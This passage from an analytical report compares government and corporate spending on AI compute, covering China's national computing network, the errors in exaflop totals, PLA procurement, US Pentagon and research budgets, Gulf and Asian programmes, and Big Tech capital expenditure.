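| 3.8 trillion yuan, industry ministry, September 2026 | To the end of 2030 | 760 billion ($113 billion) | Unclear | Announced target |

None of this is committed or spent money. Neither NDRC statement mentions a state budget of 2 trillion yuan, nor does China Daily's account of the ministry's plan.

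The network is official policy. In April 2026 the Communist Party leadership made it one of six national infrastructure networks, alongside water, power, communications, pipes and logistics. In October the central authorities called for it again in guidelines on new industries, as Xinhua's *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (2026) reports. Two weeks later, the *国家信息化“十五五”规划* (2026), summarised by Yicai, repeated the goal.

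### Moving computing to the west

The network extends a programme called East Data, West Computing, which began in 2022. Eastern cities such as Beijing and Shanghai generate much of the demand for computing, while northern and western provinces have plenty of wind and solar power. The programme steers data centres towards those provinces and links them to the cities by fibre-optic cable, so a company in Shanghai can run jobs in a distant data centre.

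China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026) describes the network as eight national hubs, ten clusters of data centres, and three zones where computing and electricity are planned together. In Inner Mongolia, one of the favoured regions, renewable electricity costs about 0.35 yuan ($0.05) per kilowatt-hour, the climate allows natural cooling for nearly ten months a year, and signals reach Beijing within 5 milliseconds. According to the NDRC, delays between the eight hubs are below 20 milliseconds, too short for a chatbot user to notice.

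Halving the price of electricity would cut the yearly cost of a data centre in Epoch AI's model by less than 4%, so cheap electricity is a fairly weak reason to move data centres to western China. The region's more important advantage is probably that it can supply enough power for a very large site.

Much of the money in western China is private. By mid-2026, 20 of China's 30 leading private computing companies had set up in Inner Mongolia, with combined investment of more than 200 billion yuan, according to China Daily. That one region's total is half of what the reported national plan would spend in an average year. The state's part in such projects is often to choose the location and provide the cables and power lines. A list of data centres in the state's programme is therefore a bad guide to state spending.

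State-owned operators are also building on a large scale. China Mobile has contracts for more than 7 gigawatts of AI data centres, nearly as much capacity as the whole 2-trillion-yuan plan would buy at American prices. Either building in China is far cheaper, or many of those sites will open with few AI chips and add the rest over several years. The second explanation seems likely given the shortage of domestic chips.

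### Idle data centres

Until recently, cities and provinces mostly built data centres for themselves. Xinhuanet's *“十五五”开局之年推进算力网建设观察* (2026) says this left compute scattered across many "islands" with incompatible standards. One city could have idle machines while a company elsewhere was short of them.

In the same article, Cao Zhiguang, vice-president of a Zhengzhou subsidiary of the server maker Sugon, says that use across the network his site belongs to rose from under 50% to full load once software could move jobs between data centres. The Zhengzhou site alone has 60,000 Chinese-made AI chips. Cao has an interest in the network's success, and both the low starting figure and the high final one make the improvement look larger. No large network stays at full load for long, because machines fail and demand varies. Still, his starting figure shows that someone in the industry thinks it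 plausible that half the capacity was idle.

SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, has warned that the rush to build could leave data centres empty, and compared it to building highways before there is traffic. His warning deserves some weight because his company sells chips for data centres and would gain if more were built. China's leader, Xi Jinping, praised Inner Mongolia's computing industry when he visited the region in October 2026, but cautioned against disorderly expansion and "involution-style" competition, in which rivals spend more and more for little gain, according to Ginger River's *China's Plan for a "High-Speed Rail" of Computing Power*. He also told officials to make sure that finished projects run efficiently, as the People's Daily article *“六张网”布局里的中国之治（一见）* (2026) reports. That instruction suggests that some of them do not.

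Rising demand may be putting some of the idle capacity to use. Xinhuanet reports that Chinese AI systems were processing more than 140 trillion tokens (short pieces of text or other data) a day in March 2026. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc tăng cường tự chủ trong ngành công nghiệp điện toán* (2026) puts the figure above 500 trillion by the end of June. If the two counts use the same method, use more than tripled in about three months, and a data centre that was half empty in 2025 could easily be busy now.

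Idle data centres and a chip shortage can exist at the same time. A local government may have bought a few hundred older chips that no model developer wants, while developers wait for data centres with large clusters of newer ones. National totals include spending on both kinds of data centre.

### Errors in the totals for Chinese compute

Chinese officials put the country's AI compute at 1,882 exaflops at the end of March 2026 and 2,185 at the end of June. One exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second. The total had reached 2,592 by the end of September, 146% more than a year earlier, according to United Daily News' *陸算力產業高速增長 賦能人工智能發展* (2026). It covers the whole country, including private companies' data centres. The same report ranks China second in the world, presumably behind the United States, so these totals hardly suggest an overlooked lead, though they have helped create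 the impression that China has a vast reserve of AI capacity that outsiders miss.

An exaflop figure means little without the precision of the calculations it refers to. AI chips can store each number in 64, 16, 8 or even 4 bits, and they work faster with fewer bits because they have less data to move and multiply. AI training has mostly used 16 bits and increasingly uses 8, while scientific simulations often need 64.

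By Nvidia's specifications, a data centre with 10,000 of its H100 chips can reach at most about 0.7 exaflops with 64-bit numbers, 10 exaflops with 16-bit numbers and 20 with 8-bit numbers. The last figure doubles to 40 if the chips can skip half the numbers because they are zeros, which many models do not allow. The quoted capacity of the same data centre can therefore differ by a factor of almost 60, depending on which of these figures is used.

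Chinese officials have usually quoted AI computing totals at 16-bit precision. On that basis, 2,592 exaflops equal about 2.6 million H100s. If the whole total were at 8-bit precision, it would equal 1.3 million, or about 650,000 if it also assumed the speedup from skipping zeros.

Mixing these measures can easily produce ratios in the thousands. El Capitan, an American government supercomputer, scores about 1.8 exaflops on the standard 64-bit test, and dividing China's total by that score gives a ratio of more than 1,400. This ratio is not evidence of hidden capacity, because it compares every AI chip in China with one machine, and low-precision calculations with high-precision ones.

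Translation also causes errors, because Chinese groups large numbers by ten thousand (万) where English uses thousands. The NDRC gave the March total as 188.2万 petaflops, or 1.882 million petaflops, a petaflop being a thousandth of an exaflop. In *6 networks, 5 years, $4 trillion*, the newsletter writer kdwalmsley notices a version of this total that is ten times too high and suspects that someone misplaced the decimal point when converting from Chinese units. The NDRC's original figure supports that explanation.

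Some totals cover all computing rather than AI alone. In November 2026 the head of the National Data Administration put China's total computing power at more than 3.1 million petaflops, or 3,100 exaflops, about a fifth more than the September figure for AI. That total includes ordinary servers that would be of little use for training a model.

All of these figures describe what the chips could do at full speed. They count idle chips the same as busy ones, and chips in small local data centres the same as those in clusters built for training. 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026) reports that 52 Chinese data centres have more than 10,000 AI chips each. These are the most likely places to train a large model, because training requires chips to exchange results constantly. The national platform for sharing compute had brought together 362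 exaflops by the end of September, about 14% of the AI total.

Better networks might make scattered chips more useful. Liu Yunjie, chief scientist at Purple Mountain Laboratories, a Chinese research centre for communications networks, has argued in the Communist Party journal *Qiushi* for what he calls a high-speed rail for computing power. He cites tests in which training across sites 2,000 kilometres apart reached 98% of the efficiency of a single site, according to Ginger River. If that held for the largest training runs, the gap between China's total compute and its usable compute would be much smaller. But Liu's laboratory works on such networks, and the tests do not show that dozens of data centres with different owners and chips could do the same.

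A deputy head of a Chinese institute for the information industry expects China's AI compute to approach 10,000 exaflops by 2030, with 85% used for inference. That would leave about 1,500 exaflops for everything else, including training and research by all of China's developers.

The ministry's target of 9,800 exaflops by the end of 2030 requires growth of about 37% a year from September 2026, far below the recent rate of 146%. Officials may have chosen a target they were certain to beat, or they may expect limited chip supply to slow growth.

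### What the army's contract notices show

Liu also wrote that a shortage of computing power would constrain national defence. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, could in principle use civilian data centres without building its own. Its direct purchases are easier to study, because PLA units publish notices when they seek suppliers and when they award contracts.

*Harnessed Lightning* (2021), a study by CSET, the Georgetown policy centre, draws on more than 66,000 procurement records that PLA units and state-owned defence companies published between April and November 2020. The researchers found 343 contracts for AI-related equipment, about one record in 200, and identified 273 suppliers. Many of the purchases were for analysing intelligence, predicting when equipment would need repair, waging information warfare, or helping autonomous vehicles navigate and recognise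 targets. CSET estimated that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI-related systems.

That estimate extrapolates from a small sample and predates ChatGPT. Spending has probably grown since, but even five times the estimate, $8 billion a year, would be less than the $9.9 billion Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in a single quarter of 2026. The purposes also differ. A drone that recognises ships needs a small, specialised model, which costs a tiny fraction as much to train as a frontier model.

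CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025) examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence groups and research institutes were still the leading suppliers, but most of the organisations that won at least two contracts were newer suppliers with no declared state ownership. The PLA therefore draws on a wide commercial market, and sanctions on a few well-known defence companies would miss many of its suppliers.

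The later study found about 119 notices a month and the earlier one about 43, but the difference is not a reliable measure of growth. The two studies collected and selected records differently, and suppliers had more reason to describe their products as AI after ChatGPT's release.

Public notices leave out classified purchases, which matter most for any secret programme. They also miss work by the PLA's own laboratories and universities unless those buy something openly, and the military may not need a contract to use an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Notices can also make the military's AI effort look larger than it is, because they may describe ordinary software as intelligent and an award does not show that the supplier delivered a working system.

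The notices are good evidence that ordinary PLA units buy specialised AI tools from many suppliers. Because of these omissions, they are much weaker evidence against a large classified project, whose managers would have good reason to keep its purchases out of public records. Such a project would still need tens of thousands of advanced chips to train a frontier model, which would have to come from the same limited supply that China's civilian data centres compete for.

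## Government AI programmes in the United States, the Gulf and elsewhere

The American government publishes far more about its AI spending than China's does. The largest figure is the Pentagon's April 2026 request for $102.5 billion for drones and AI in a single package, about 24 times what all federal agencies spend on AI research in a year. Congress had still not passed the package in November.

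### American research budgets

Federal agencies report their AI research each year in a supplement to the president's budget. According to the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), they had about $4.2 billion for it in fiscal 2025, which ended in September 2025, and the administration requested $2.8 billion for fiscal 2026. Without the Pentagon and DARPA, the civilian totals are about $3.3 billion and $2.2 billion. (Recorded Future's $2.8 billion, cited earlier, is a civilian figure for fiscal 2025, so the match with the 2026 request is a coincidence.)

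The actual cut is probably smaller than a third. The National Science and Technology Council notes that agencies tend to spend more on high-priority research than the president requests, and its 2026 figures do not include what Congress later approved.

The $4.2 billion is based on a wide definition of AI research. It includes $2.4 billion for programmes mainly about AI and $1.8 billion for the AI portion of programmes with another main purpose. The National Institutes of Health, which fund medical research, had the largest civilian share at nearly $1.3 billion. More than $500 million of that was for managing and analysing large data sets.

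Testing frontier models takes very little of the federal budget. NIST, the American standards agency, would raise the budget of CAISI, its AI testing centre, from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027 (NIST 2026). At its third-quarter 2026 rate, Anthropic spends $28 million on compute and infrastructure in about six hours.

### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. It directs the Energy Department to connect the supercomputers and scientific data of its 17 national laboratories, and to add AI models and automated laboratories that can propose and run experiments. An executive order cannot provide new money, so the mission depends on the funding Congress gives the department.

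Government Executive (2026) reports that the budget request for fiscal 2027 includes $1.2 billion for AI across the Energy Department, some of it for seven AI supercomputers. According to Scientific American (2026), Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has told a House committee that the government will spend $5 billion on promoting AI in science, although total federal research funding is due to fall in 2027. The $5 billion may well include the Energy Department's money, so adding the two figures could count the same money twice.

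The laboratories could end up with more computers than these sums would buy, because companies pay part of the cost. In October 2025 the department announced that it would work with Nvidia and Oracle to build a system of 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago. It also announced a $1 billion partnership with the chip designer AMD for two machines at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. AMD and its partners would supply the machines and the capital, the department would host the machines, and both sides would share the computing time.

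By a rough calculation, the Argonne system could complete a training run as large as the biggest of 2025, which used 10^26 calculations, in about 15 days. A Blackwell chip can perform about 2.25 × 10^15 calculations a second with 16-bit numbers, and a large training run might achieve 35% of that. The whole system would then manage about 7.9 × 10^19 calculations a second. Scientists with other work to do would have to give up the machine for two weeks, and the laboratory would also need the data and the staff. But chips on this scale would put a frontier-sized training run within the physical reach of a government laboratory, which is not apparent from the $1.2 billion budget line alone.

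### What the Pentagon asked for

The Pentagon has requested $1.45 trillion for fiscal 2027. Congress would provide $1.1 trillion of this through the usual annual spending bills and $350 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets a simple majority in the Senate pass certain budget measures. Nearly all the new money for drones and AI is in the reconciliation request.

The *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), from the Department of War (the administration's additional name for the Department of Defense), divides the $102.5 billion into four items. One of these is drones, at $53.6 billion, which includes $16.9 billion to buy unmanned aircraft, vehicles and vessels, $14.4 billion for defences against enemy drones, $13.5 billion for logistics such as leased sites and thousands of containers, and $4.3 billion for personnel and training. Only $4.5 billion is for the software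 and testing that would let autonomous systems work together, so counting the whole drone budget as AI spending would greatly overstate the total.

The remaining $48.9 billion is closer to what most people mean by AI. Of this, $46 billion would pay for "sovereign AI infrastructure", mostly government-owned computing centres. Another $2.4 billion is for "AI-enabled deterrence", whose details are classified, and $500 million is for demonstration projects, including the automation of cyber operations and intelligence reports.

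The Pentagon argues that it should own the computers because its units have bought clusters of AI chips piecemeal, which wastes money and leaves the clusters unconnected. It wants regional centres in the United States and abroad, a "strategic training core", and smaller computers in containers that can travel with troops. Contractors would own and run some of the sites.

At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, $46 billion would buy about 1.2 gigawatts of data centres, nearly two-thirds of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The real capacity would be lower, because secure military sites cost more and some of the money is for containers. MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, describes the $46 billion as a multi-year effort, so the capacity would also take time to build. The military could use a training core to build large models from scratch or to adapt existing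 models to its own data, which takes much less compute. Adapting existing models seems more likely at first, because the Pentagon does not employ the large research teams that frontier developers do.

The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) gives a smaller figure for the same programme, $29.5 billion. This figure covers research and equipment purchases but leaves out operations, construction and classified funding, which probably explains most of the difference.

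### What Congress has done with the request

Most of the drone money would go to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a little-known office that tests unmanned systems with special forces. Its budget would rise about 240-fold, from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). Only $1 billion of the $54.6 billion is in the regular budget.

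The House's defence policy bill and the Senate committee's version would both authorise the $1 billion in regular funding, though the Senate committee wants to limit the group's access to its funds until the Pentagon submits reports that Congress required in earlier years. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that Senate appropriators have since proposed an extra $3 billion for the group. House appropriators called the reliance on reconciliation "risky and uncoordinated".

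By mid-October the government was running on stopgap funding, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would seek at least $350 billion through reconciliation whatever happened in the midterm elections, according to Defense Daily's *Hegseth Pushes For Reconciliation With At Least $350 Billion For Defense* (2026). In November Trump urged the Senate to approve the money immediately. Majority control was about to shift to the Democrats after the elections, and a government shutdown was possible on 11 December. Defense Daily's *Trump Urges Senate To Move ‘Immediately’ On $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill* calls the bill's prospects tenuous.

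The $46 billion has therefore been announced but not committed, and at present it looks more likely to fail than to pass. If only the annual bills pass, the autonomous warfare group could get between $1 billion and about $4 billion. China's government has not committed the 2 trillion yuan reported for its network either.

The request also contains tools that resemble China's. The Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital, which the Department of War describes as an internal investment bank, would receive $20 billion to cover the expected cost to taxpayers of lending under an existing authority of $200 billion. A new National Security Investment Fund would start with $1 billion and could buy into AI hardware, minerals, energy and ports. Neither the $20 billion nor the $1 billion should be included in a total for AI unless we know what share AI companies would get.

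### Contract ceilings

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon gave contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, with a ceiling of $200 million each. The Pentagon may spend up to that amount on each contract but is not required to. When it signed with OpenAI in June, it committed about $2 million, or 1% of the ceiling.

The four contracts would total $800 million at full value, about 8% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. They pay for prototypes and the use of existing models, so their size is a poor measure of what the military can do with AI.

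### The intelligence budget

Since 2007 American law has required the government to publish one total for the National Intelligence Program, which pays for the CIA and most of the work of the other intelligence agencies. The Pentagon publishes a separate total for military intelligence. For fiscal 2026 the administration requested $81.9 billion for the National Intelligence Program and $33.6 billion for military intelligence, or $115.5 billion together. The government refuses to give any breakdown by agency or programme, saying this could harm national security.

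The single total for intelligence spending doesn't show how much goes to AI, because it also covers satellites, salaries, listening stations and agents. Even the agencies' internal budgets may have no clear line for AI. A satellite contract can include software that recognises ships, and an agency may run a language model on some of the cloud servers it rents for many purposes. Most intelligence spending is also included in the Pentagon's budget, so adding the two totals counts that portion twice.

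The National Science and Technology Council lists the National Security Agency and IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, as participants in federal research, but its budget tables have no line for either.

The total puts some limits on what the agencies could spend on AI. If a tenth of the $115.5 billion went to AI, that would be $11.6 billion a year, slightly more than Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expenses for one quarter of 2026. At that rate, the agencies would need more than three years to pay for a one-gigawatt data centre. The total grew by only about $9 billion in two years, from $106.3 billion in fiscal 2024, and part of that was inflation. A much larger new programme would have had to displace satellites or staff. The main weakness of this argument is that the programme could instead have drawn on classified Pentagon money outside the intelligence budget.

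Outsiders have seen a detailed breakdown of the US intelligence budget only once in recent times, when Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, leaked the 2013 budget. It totalled $52.6 billion, including $14.7 billion for the CIA and $10.8 billion for the National Security Agency (NSA). His documents also described a $79.7 million research programme that included work on a quantum computer able to break encryption. The Washington Post reported that the NSA seemed no closer to success than civilian scientists. One example from another technology proves little about AI, but it shows that a secret research programme can exist without being ahead of civilian research.

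### Does China's government spend more?

In May 2025 Recorded Future judged that government-led AI funding in China probably exceeded US federal and state spending combined, but that China's central government alone probably spent slightly less than the US federal government. The Chinese lead therefore comes from local governments and guidance funds.

The strongest evidence for such a lead is the estimate by Beraja and colleagues, which averages about $18 billion a year, more than four times the $4.2 billion for American federal AI research. The comparison is uncertain because the estimate uses a broad definition of AI and includes partners' money. If only a quarter of the $18 billion were public money for AI more narrowly defined, the two countries would spend about the same.

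The American figure is also too low because it leaves out weapons purchases, classified programmes and the tax relief that states give to data centres. At the illustrative 6% sales tax used earlier, exempting four gigawatts of new data centres would cost the states about $5 billion, more than the federal AI research budget.

Recorded Future was probably right that China's government spent more on AI than the US government in 2025, but the margin is very uncertain and depends mostly on what counts as AI. If Congress approved the Pentagon's $46 billion, the US could move ahead for a few years. This comparison covers only public money, and Recorded Future found that private investment in American AI companies far exceeds that in Chinese ones.

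### The United Arab Emirates

Abu Dhabi, the richest emirate in the UAE, invests in AI mainly through two companies, G42 and MGX. G42 builds data centres and AI systems, and its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser. G42 and the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala set up MGX, an investment company, in 2024.

MGX has bought shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and it was one of the founding investors in Stargate, OpenAI's American data-centre venture. MGX usually does not say how much it paid. In October 2025 a group that includes MGX, BlackRock, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to buy Aligned Data Centers, an American operator, for $40 billion. That price includes debt and the other investors' money, so it is a poor measure of Abu Dhabi's contribution.

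The Emirates' largest figure is its March 2025 promise to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, in AI, chips, energy and manufacturing. That averages $140 billion a year, roughly a quarter of the Emirates' annual economic output. The Emirates could use its large savings to invest at that rate for a time, but could hardly do so for a decade without borrowing heavily or counting other investors' money. The share meant for AI is not public.

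G42 is building a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. One gigawatt is for Stargate UAE, which OpenAI and Oracle would operate, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. In return for American approval, the Emirates agreed to finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates.

Some of the best-documented investment goes from American companies to the Emirates. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, and in November 2025 it said its spending in the Emirates would total $15.2 billion between 2023 and 2029. Spending on Emirati AI projects therefore includes a good deal of American corporate money.

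### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia set up HUMAIN in May 2025 as a company of its sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund. HUMAIN plans to build 1.9 gigawatts of data centres by 2030 and 6.6 gigawatts by 2034. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, put the cost of the plan at $77 billion. At Epoch AI's price per gigawatt, 6.6 gigawatts would cost about $250 billion. Saudi land and power may be cheaper, but the gap is so wide that the $77 billion is unlikely to include most of the chips. Customers or partners would presumably have to pay for those.

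The amounts HUMAIN has publicly disclosed raising or spending are far smaller. In January 2026 it agreed with a Saudi state infrastructure fund on up to $1.2 billion in financing for 250 megawatts of capacity. A month later it announced that it had invested $3 billion in xAI, Elon Musk's American AI company. That stake became a holding in SpaceX when xAI and SpaceX merged.

### Whether shares or data centres give a state capability

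A minority share in an AI company gives a state a claim on profits and perhaps some information about the business, but not the model's parameters or the methods that produced them. MGX, for example, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which compete with each other and have strong reason not to share technical secrets with an investor in all three. The American government can also review foreign investments and restrict an investor's access to sensitive technology.

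Hosting a data centre gives a state more control over the chips, since they are on its territory. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and HUMAIN each to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. On the same assumptions as for Argonne, 35,000 of these chips could perform 10^26 calculations in about six weeks. A host government that took control of them would have enough compute for a training run as large as the biggest of 2025.

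A host state that seized American-run servers would still need researchers who know how to use them, and it would probably lose access to repairs, software support and more chips. The servers would be out of date within a few years. The American operators would notice the seizure at once, so it would be a bad way to develop a model secretly. Hosting gives a state bargaining power and a reserve of compute for an emergency, but American companies hold most of the capability as long as they run the machines.

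The Gulf states gain more lasting capability from their own research. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, a government body, released the open-weight model Falcon 180B in 2023 after training it on up to 4,096 chips rented from Amazon. In 2025 G42 and an Abu Dhabi university released K2 Think, a reasoning model based on Alibaba's Qwen. In Riyadh, HUMAIN offers an Arabic model called ALLaM. These projects have trained people who could work on something larger, but none of the models was close to the frontier when it appeared, and Falcon and K2 Think relied on foreign compute or a foreign base model.

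### Europe and Asia

**European Union.** The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would mobilise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI chips each. Most of the €200 billion is private money that companies had separately pledged, and public money would cover about a third of a gigafactory's equipment. The machines already running come from an older programme of supercomputers and smaller "AI factories", worth about €10 billion between 2021 and 2027. The largest is JUPITER in Germany, which opened in September 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia chips.

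**United Kingdom.** The government set aside £2 billion for its AI plan in the 2025 spending review, which covers about four years. Half is for public computing, which ministers want to expand twentyfold by 2030. The main machine so far is Isambard-AI in Bristol, which cost £225 million and went into full operation in July 2025. It has 5,448 Nvidia chips, about a twentieth as many as one planned European gigafactory.

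In November 2024 Japan announced more than 10 trillion yen of public support for AI and chips by fiscal 2030. About 6 trillion yen is for subsidies and research, and the rest is for investments and loan guarantees. The chip maker Rapidus has been a leading recipient, and in July 2025 it produced its first prototypes of advanced 2-nanometre transistors. The industry ministry's draft budget for fiscal 2026 included 387 billion yen for domestic AI models, data and robotics. This is a better guide to AI spending than the 10 trillion yen, which also covers chips.

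**South Korea.** A national growth fund of 150 trillion won, launched in December 2025, is meant to invest about 30 trillion in AI over five years. Half the fund's money comes from government-guaranteed bonds and half from private investors. South Korea also runs a competition to build national AI models, with public chips and data as the prize. It chose five teams in August 2025 and dropped two, including the internet company Naver's, in January 2026. The state pays for only part of the development, since the teams come from established technology companies.

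**India.** The IndiaAI Mission, approved in March 2024, has a budget of 104 billion rupees ($1.2 billion) over five years, 44% of it for computing. It rents chips from private data centres and offers them to researchers and start-ups at a subsidised price. More than 38,000 chips were available by late 2025. Sarvam, a start-up that received this support, presented models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters in February 2026. Spending began slowly. The government cut the mission's budget for its first full financial year from 5.5 billion rupees to 1.7 billion.

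**Russia.** Russia's federal AI project had a budget of about 30 billion roubles (less than $0.4 billion) for 2021 to 2024. AI work now continues under a wider "data economy" programme that runs to 2030. The state-controlled bank Sberbank develops the GigaChat models and released a preview of an open-weight version with 702 billion parameters in November 2025. The national strategy aims for one exaflop of supercomputing by 2030. That equals about 15,000 Nvidia H100s if measured at 64-bit precision, and far fewer at the lower precision used for AI.

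### State programmes outside China

The table converts other currencies at rounded average rates for 2025. Announced money includes funding requested from a legislature. The yearly figure is blank where the government has given no end date.

| State | Programme | Sum | Period | Sum per year | Stage of the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Federal AI research | $4.2 billion | Fiscal 2025 | $4.2 billion | Committed |
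| United States | Energy Department AI | $1.2 billion | Fiscal 2027 | $1.2 billion | Announced (request) |
| United States | Pentagon AI infrastructure | $46 billion | Several years | – | Announced (request) |
| United States | Pentagon drone programme | $53.6 billion | Several years | – | Announced (request) |
| United Arab Emirates | Investment in the US, all industries | $1.4 trillion | Ten years from 2025 | $140 billion | Announced |
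| Saudi Arabia | HUMAIN data centres | $77 billion | 2025–2034 | About $8 billion | Announced |
| Saudi Arabia | HUMAIN's stake in xAI | $3 billion | One purchase, 2026 | – | Spent |
| European Union | AI gigafactories, public and private | €20 billion ($23 billion) | No end date | – | Announced |
| European Union | Supercomputers and AI factories | €10 billion ($11 billion) | 2021–2027 | €1.4 billion ($1.6 billion) | Partly spent |
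| United Kingdom | AI plan | £2 billion ($2.6 billion) | About four years | £0.5 billion ($0.7 billion) | Announced |
| Japan | AI and chips | 10 trillion yen ($67 billion) | Fiscal 2024–2030 | 1.4 trillion yen ($9.5 billion) | Announced, partly spent |
| South Korea | AI share of the growth fund, public and private | 30 trillion won ($21 billion) | Five years | 6 trillion won ($4.2 billion) | Announced |
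| India | IndiaAI Mission | 104 billion rupees ($1.2 billion) | Five years | 21 billion rupees ($0.24 billion) | Announced, partly spent |
| Russia | Federal AI project | About 30 billion roubles ($0.4 billion) | 2021–2024 | 7.5 billion roubles ($0.1 billion) | Announced budget |

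## Commercial spending on frontier AI and the size of the gap

Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion on capital expenditure in 2026, nearly five times what the Pentagon has requested for AI infrastructure over several years. Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta together plan to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion. A generous estimate of Chinese state-backed AI money is about an eighth of that. Both the four companies' total and the Chinese estimate include a lot of spending on things other than frontier models.

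### What the four American companies spend

The four companies update their full-year forecasts every quarter. The figures in the table are from *Follow the CAPEX*, for which Fitzgerald (2026) collected them from the companies' results.

| Company | Forecast for 2026, made in January | Forecast for 2026, made in October | Spent, July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | $78.7 billion |
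| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | $51.4 billion |
| Microsoft | Over $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion | $45.2 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion | $34.9 billion |
| Total | Over $640 billion | $720–740 billion | $210 billion |

By the end of September the companies had spent more than $515 billion. They need to spend another $205 billion to $225 billion to meet their forecasts, about as much as they spent in the third quarter, so the forecasts look realistic. Press totals for the forecasts vary a little, from about $725 billion after the first-quarter results to $750 billion in The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026). The differences probably come from rounding and whether a newspaper uses the top or bottom of each company's range.

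Microsoft is the only one of the four that lowered its forecast in October. It spent $45.2 billion in the third quarter instead of the $50 billion it had expected, because some suppliers delivered data-centre capacity late, according to CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears*. Supply delays can hold back spending even when a company has plenty of money, and a government trying to spend quickly would face the same problem.

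Capex also excludes some of the companies' construction. Meta owns 20% of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and will lease them from 2028 and 2029. Other investors provide most of that money, so most of it will never appear in Meta's capex. Alphabet has $924 billion of future purchase commitments, but adding them to its future capex would count the same chips twice.

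Fitzgerald expects the four companies to spend about $1 trillion in 2027 unless the industry slows down. They may struggle to sustain that. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital spending, fell 70% in a year to $62 billion. Meta (2026) reported negative free cash flow of $2.1 billion for the third quarter, and Alphabet's was negative $9.1 billion. If investors lost patience, American spending could fall quickly, while a state could keep paying for political reasons.

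### How much of it pays for frontier models

Amazon's $220 billion includes robots, semiconductors and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Its cloud business, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion of the third-quarter total, or about 65%. AWS rents computers to other organisations, and much of what they run, such as shop websites and payroll systems, is unrelated to frontier AI.

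The other companies' accounts show roughly what they buy. Alphabet spent about 65% of its third-quarter technical infrastructure budget on servers and network equipment and 35% on data centres. Yicai reports that about three-quarters of Microsoft's capex went on short-lived assets, mainly AI chips and ordinary processors. The same chips can train models and answer customers' questions, so these figures don't show how much spending goes to each.

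A large share of commercial AI spending goes to serving cloud customers and running inference. Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in a year to $30.7 billion in the third quarter. Meta told investors that its new AI app, Muse, needs a lot of compute to run and that the company hopes to make it more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year.

Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 suggest that less than about $180 billion of the $730 billion pays for research and training at the leading frontier AI developers. This rough ceiling assumes that these developers use less than half of the compute the $730 billion buys, and that half of their share goes to research and training, as at OpenAI. The true figure is probably well below $180 billion because some of the $730 billion has nothing to do with AI.

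A more direct measure is Alphabet's operating loss on activities it does not assign to any one business. The loss was $7.7 billion in the third quarter, about 15% of Alphabet's capex for the quarter, and the company said it mainly reflected AI research and development, according to CNA's *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens*. The two figures overlap, since research expenses include a yearly charge for chips bought earlier, but the comparison suggests that treating Alphabet's capex as its budget for making Gemini would be misleading.

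### What OpenAI and Anthropic plan to spend

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, so their spending plans largely cover the same data centres. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in November 2025 that the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, an average of $175 billion a year. In February 2026 CNBC reported that OpenAI had told investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030, or about $120 billion a year if spread over five years. OpenAI may have lowered its plans, or it may expect to spend most of the $1.4 trillion after 2030.

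Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expenses for the third quarter of 2026 are running at an annual rate of about $40 billion. Of its commitments, $70 billion falls due in the first twelve months, so its spending must increase substantially whether or not its revenue keeps up.

The two companies' spending is useful here mainly as a measure of what it costs to run one frontier developer, including serving its customers.

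### Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance

Alibaba publishes the most detail of the large Chinese AI companies. It spent 50.5 billion yuan on capex between July and September 2026, 60% more than a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*. Including the previous quarter's 67.7 billion, it spent about 118 billion yuan ($18 billion) in six months, nearly a third of the 380 billion yuan three-year plan it announced in February 2025.

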